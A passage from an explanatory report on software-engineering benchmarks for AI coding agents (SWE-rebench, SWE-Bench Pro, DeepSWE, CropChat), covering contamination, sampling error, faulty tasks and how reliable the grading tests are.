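The main weakness is quality control. OpenAI had three developers read every candidate for Verified, whereas SWE-rebench uses a model trained on those developers' ratings. In a trial on 413 ratings, the model matched the developers' ratings of test fairness 67% of the time and of issue clarity 79% of the time. However, 80% of the issues in the trial had the same clarity label, so a program that always gave that label would have done about as well.

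### Version 2 of SWE-rebench

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the method to 20 programming languages. Despite its name, version 2 isn't a newer edition of the benchmark. It is a training set of 32,079 tasks from 2014 to 2025, so it has no date filter to protect a test. It does show how much an automatic pipeline discards:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
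|---|---|
| Candidates from suitable repositories | 583,809 |
| With a working environment and a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| With a clear enough issue | 33,049 |
| With the same results in three runs | 32,079 |

An agent now sets up each repository once, using its most recent task, and all the older tasks share that environment. In a trial on 103 tasks with known installations, the agent found the right fail-to-pass tests for up to 27% of tasks with one attempt and up to 63% with ten. For the full collection, it had only one attempt per repository, and the setup worked for about 20% of them. The set therefore favours projects that are easy to install and old tasks that still run in a newer environment.

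Three language models check whether each issue is clear, and a task is removed if any of them rates its issue unclear. This step removed a fifth of the tasks. In a trial against the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening, one model with the same instructions caught only 10% of the underspecified issues. Three models should catch more, but many unclear tasks probably remain.

Badertdinov and colleagues also label tasks with suspected faults, such as tests that require a name the issue doesn't mention. In a small sample, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts but only 6% of the labelled ones.

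### The sampling error of a small round

A strict date filter leaves few tasks. The SWE-rebench round for January 2026 had 48 tasks, and the February round had 57. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the organisers then switched to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May.

If a model solves a share $p$ of all the tasks that could have been chosen, its score on $n$ random ones has a standard error of

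$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that solves about half, this gives:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.2 points | ±14 points |
| 57 | 6.6 points | ±13 points |
| 110 | 4.8 points | ±9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4 points |

SWE-rebench publishes standard errors, but they measure only how much a score varies across five runs on the same tasks. For GPT-4.1 in March and April 2025, the published error was 1.1 points. The choice of about 105 tasks adds an error of roughly 4.3 points, so the published figure understates the uncertainty about how well the model would do on other issues.

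Comparing two models in the same round is more precise, because both get the same tasks. If one succeeds where the other fails on 20% of the 110 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/110}$, or 4.3 points, so a lead must be about eight points to be significant. Averaging over several runs reduces the required lead somewhat.

Comparisons between rounds are much less reliable. The January scores below come from AI-Radar, and the February scores from its article *SWE-rebench: February Results*:

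| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The same five models all gained between 13 and 21 points within a month. The February tasks may have been easier, and the rules also changed. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the organisers replaced the 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text a model can hold at once. Chance could also explain much of the rise, since the 13.6-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is only 1.4 standard errors. The other models' gains add little evidence against this, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the scores together.

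Combining rounds reduces the standard error but makes the tasks older. A standard error of two points requires about 625 tasks, or nearly six rounds of 110. If each round covers two and a half months, that takes more than a year, and the oldest tasks would predate many of the models. In June 2026, Andriushchenko (2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*) published 860 tasks from all the rounds, sorted by month, with more to follow. An evaluator can use the small recent part or the large older one, but neither gives both fresh tasks and precise scores for the newest models.

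### How refreshed tasks become training data

A new task stays held out only until a company trains a model on data from after the issue was fixed. Publishing the task in a benchmark can speed this up, because it then comes with an environment and tests, which developers need to train agents by trial and error. Badertdinov and colleagues, for example, released SWE-rebench for training agents as well as evaluating them.

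Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of this reuse in *SWE-at-Scale*. They reversed fixes from SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live and two other collections, and used 13,407 of them to train a model that inserts realistic bugs into working code. They excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified to keep their evaluation clean, but the newer benchmarks had no such protection because their fixes were the training material.

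The trained model can produce almost unlimited tasks containing artificial bugs, so it could also replace benchmarks built from old GitHub issues. Four coding models solved only 17% to 37% of the tasks from its harder version. When experienced engineers compared these bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, they judged the artificial bug more realistic 61% of the time.

However, the code before the bug was inserted is public. In this experiment, it came from the same files as the tasks in Verified, with the original fixes applied. A model that remembers such a file can restore the correct code without working out what is wrong, even though the bug is new and the model can't remember an issue describing it.

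### Restrictive licences and private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a project of the data company Scale AI, relies on licensing and restricted access to code, instead of dates, to limit contamination. Its 1,865 tasks come from copyleft and private commercial repositories. A copyleft licence lets people use and change code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. The hope is that AI companies will avoid training on such code to stay out of legal trouble.

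Some dataset makers avoid copyleft code. SWE-rebench, for example, accepts only repositories with permissive licences, which don't require derivative works to be shared under the same terms. But anyone can download copyleft code from GitHub, and you can't tell from a licence whether a company has trained on the code.

The 731 public tasks come from 11 repositories, and the other 1,134 tasks aren't public. Private code is much better protected from contamination, but outside researchers can't inspect the private tests or reproduce the scores. This matters because the public tasks turned out to have many faults.

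OpenAI found that recall was rarer on Pro. This is consistent with the licences working, but Pro's longer fixes could also explain it.

Pro is also meant to solve the problem of unstated requirements. People added lists of requirements to the issue texts, along with the names of functions and classes that the tests use. In a task like pylint-4551, an agent would then be told to name its function `get_annotation`.

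### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

These precautions didn't keep the benchmark difficult for long. According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the tasks and published its findings in July 2026.

An automatic filter compared the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times in its own environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 of them broken (34.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

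The faults included overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, as in Verified, as well as prompts that pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 69 of these. That leaves at least 36 passed tasks that the engineers judged to have misleading or incomplete prompts or overly strict tests. The same calculation with the agents' counts gives 26.

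As with the faulty tasks in Verified, the model may have inferred what was missing or remembered the original fixes. The audit doesn't separate these explanations or estimate how much of the rise came from memory.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. The repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, still uses the old public fixes, so models could still have seen them during training.

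### Tasks written from scratch

DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, comes close to what OpenAI asked for. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. The solutions were never merged into the projects. Engineers wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, regardless of the names or structure the agent chooses. Agents work without internet access. According to *MemTrace* (2026), 34 of the tasks are in Python, 35 in TypeScript and 34 in Go, with five each in JavaScript and Rust.

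In AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), a recorded talk, James Shi of Datacurve describes the benchmark. Many of the task authors maintain the projects they write for, so they know what a realistic request looks like. The prompts average 2,158 characters, about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines, roughly five times as long as SWE-bench Pro's. Some requests have several parts, such as supporting both synchronous and asynchronous calls to a function. Shi says that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two thirds of the attempts his team examined. Short bug fixes rarely test whether a model completes every part of a request.

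The new tasks also separate models that score close together on Verified. In tests by Chen and colleagues, who built the bug generator, four models had these scores:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.0% | 58.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 24.3% |

The DeepSWE tasks are much longer, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure contamination. The change of leader could easily be due to chance, since the difference is 4.7 points on 113 tasks. The Verified scores also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 46.8% in the experiment with disguised repositories.

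### Do the handwritten tests work?

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, checked the grading of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted 50 tasks from each benchmark three times, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether each patch was correct. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 150 | 150 |
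| Passed the tests | 82 | 39 |
| Passed, but the judge considered it wrong | 28 | 26 |
| Failed, but the judge considered it correct | 26 | 5 |

DeepSWE's tests rejected far fewer patches that the judge considered correct than Pro's did, which was one of DeepSWE's main aims. But the judge considered two thirds of the patches that passed DeepSWE's tests incorrect. If the judge's verdicts replaced the test results, DeepSWE's success rate in this sample would fall from 26% to 12%. Pro's would only fall from 55% to 53%, because its tests rejected nearly as many correct patches as they accepted incorrect ones.

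The judge may have been too demanding, particularly on long tasks, where a reviewer can always find something missing. Shi reports that Datacurve's own review, by experts and AI judges, found fewer errors of both kinds in DeepSWE than in Pro. Both reviews found that DeepSWE is less likely than Pro to reject correct work. It is still unclear whether DeepSWE accepts too much wrong work, and people would have to inspect the disputed patches to find out.

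Within days of the release, Kim (2026) ran a simpler check for *Auditing DeepSWE*, testing each reference solution against its own tests. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a Docker component. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a flaky test or something that changed after Datacurve built the images. Those four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark, about the share of Verified that evaluators often leave out.

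### How DeepSWE will age

DeepSWE's tasks were new in May 2026, but their tests and reference solutions have been public since then in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* package. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A model with a training cutoff after May 2026 may have seen all the tests and solutions.

A careful company can keep DeepSWE's answers out of its training data more easily than SWE-bench's, though. Augustin's two lines are in every later copy of Django, whereas a DeepSWE solution isn't part of the project it was written for, so filtering out the benchmark package and any copies of it should remove most of the exposure. This protection weakens if the project's developers later add the same feature themselves, which is quite possible when maintainers choose the tasks.

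Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Datacurve builds training data for coding models, and Shi describes DeepSWE as one way to find out whether such data works. If Datacurve's training tasks resemble its test tasks, customers' models could improve on DeepSWE without seeing any answers. Some of that improvement might carry over to ordinary programming, but a DeepSWE score alone wouldn't show how much.

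The tasks also cover only part of a programmer's work. Shi acknowledges that finding bugs and reorganising code are underrepresented. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites tasks as more realistic user requests, found only 19 suitable tasks in DeepSWE, all of them feature requests, and used Verified and SWE-bench Pro instead. Old bug reports are therefore still useful as raw material, even to researchers who know their faults.

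### Tasks from sessions with coding agents

The way programmers work has also changed. Many now describe what they want to an agent and correct it as it goes. Lu and colleagues turn records of such sessions into tasks, so their benchmark is closer to current practice than one built from old bug reports.

The SessionFarmer program matches each conversation with the code changes it produced. It discards side conversations and groups the rest into pieces of work that each have a single goal. A language model then writes a complete task description, because the developer's first message is rarely enough. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement came from a later message.

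More than half of the original changes included no tests, so an AI agent writes them. To check the tests, another agent makes broken versions of the original solution, each violating one requirement, and the tests have to reject all of them. A third agent then attempts the task without seeing the original solution. If its patch looks correct but fails, or looks wrong but passes, the first agent revises the tests.

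Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks where this last step had changed the tests. After the change, the tests rejected 34% of correct patches by GPT-5.6 Terra, down from 68%, but accepted 24% of wrong ones, up from 8%. Loosening the tests led to the same tradeoff in the regrading experiments on Verified.

The public benchmark, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 repositories in 14 languages. A patch succeeds only if it passes the tests and satisfies an AI judge of code quality. Kimi K3 did best, with 39.3% in the Codex scaffold, but it scored only 30.9% in the Pi scaffold.

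CropChat offers little protection against contamination, because its reference solutions are commits in public repositories and the conversations behind them are also public. Its only advantage is that this material is recent. The sessions all come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so Claude models probably wrote much of the reference code. A close match between a Claude model's patch and the reference solution could therefore reflect the model's usual style rather than memory of the task.

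CropEnterprise, a second set of 56 tasks, comes from one company's private code and will stay private. Four engineers who wrote the original code reviewed half the tasks and accepted every task description they assessed. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 20.8% on this set and 26.4% on CropChat in the same scaffold. With only 56 private tasks, the difference could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that public exposure helped.

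A company choosing an agent may find the method more useful than either set. It can produce new tasks from the company's own recent work, and no outside model should have seen the answers, provided the company hasn't let a provider train on its sessions. The scores wouldn't help the public, since nobody outside the company could check them or compare them with results from another company's code.

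### What evaluators use in late 2026

Evaluators haven't settled on one successor. OpenAI recommends neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks in its coding index with DeepSWE, according to AI Engineer. Epoch AI shows results from the DeepSWE leaderboard but still lists SWE-bench Verified, now labeled "Flawed".

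Researchers use both old and new benchmarks. The *SWE-at-Scale* paper from October 2026 still reports SWE-bench Verified scores next to DeepSWE scores. *MemTrace*, from the same month, uses DeepSWE and two benchmarks of longer tasks, SWE-EVO and SWE-Milestone. It excludes two of the 48 SWE-EVO tasks because they failed validation, so the newer benchmarks need the same maintenance as the old one.

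The maintainers of SWE-bench have mostly responded by improving how people run and check the benchmark. They repaired environments and searched submissions for copied gold patches. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) welcomed their new run of current models because it didn't rely on the model companies' own scores. Using a common scaffold makes such results easier to compare, but it doesn't reduce the models' exposure to the old fixes.

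The SWE-bench team has built separate benchmarks for new kinds of tasks. Its multilingual set has 300 tasks from 42 repositories, and ProgramBench, available since May 2026, tests whether models can write whole programs from scratch. The leaderboard still shows the 500-task Verified set by default.
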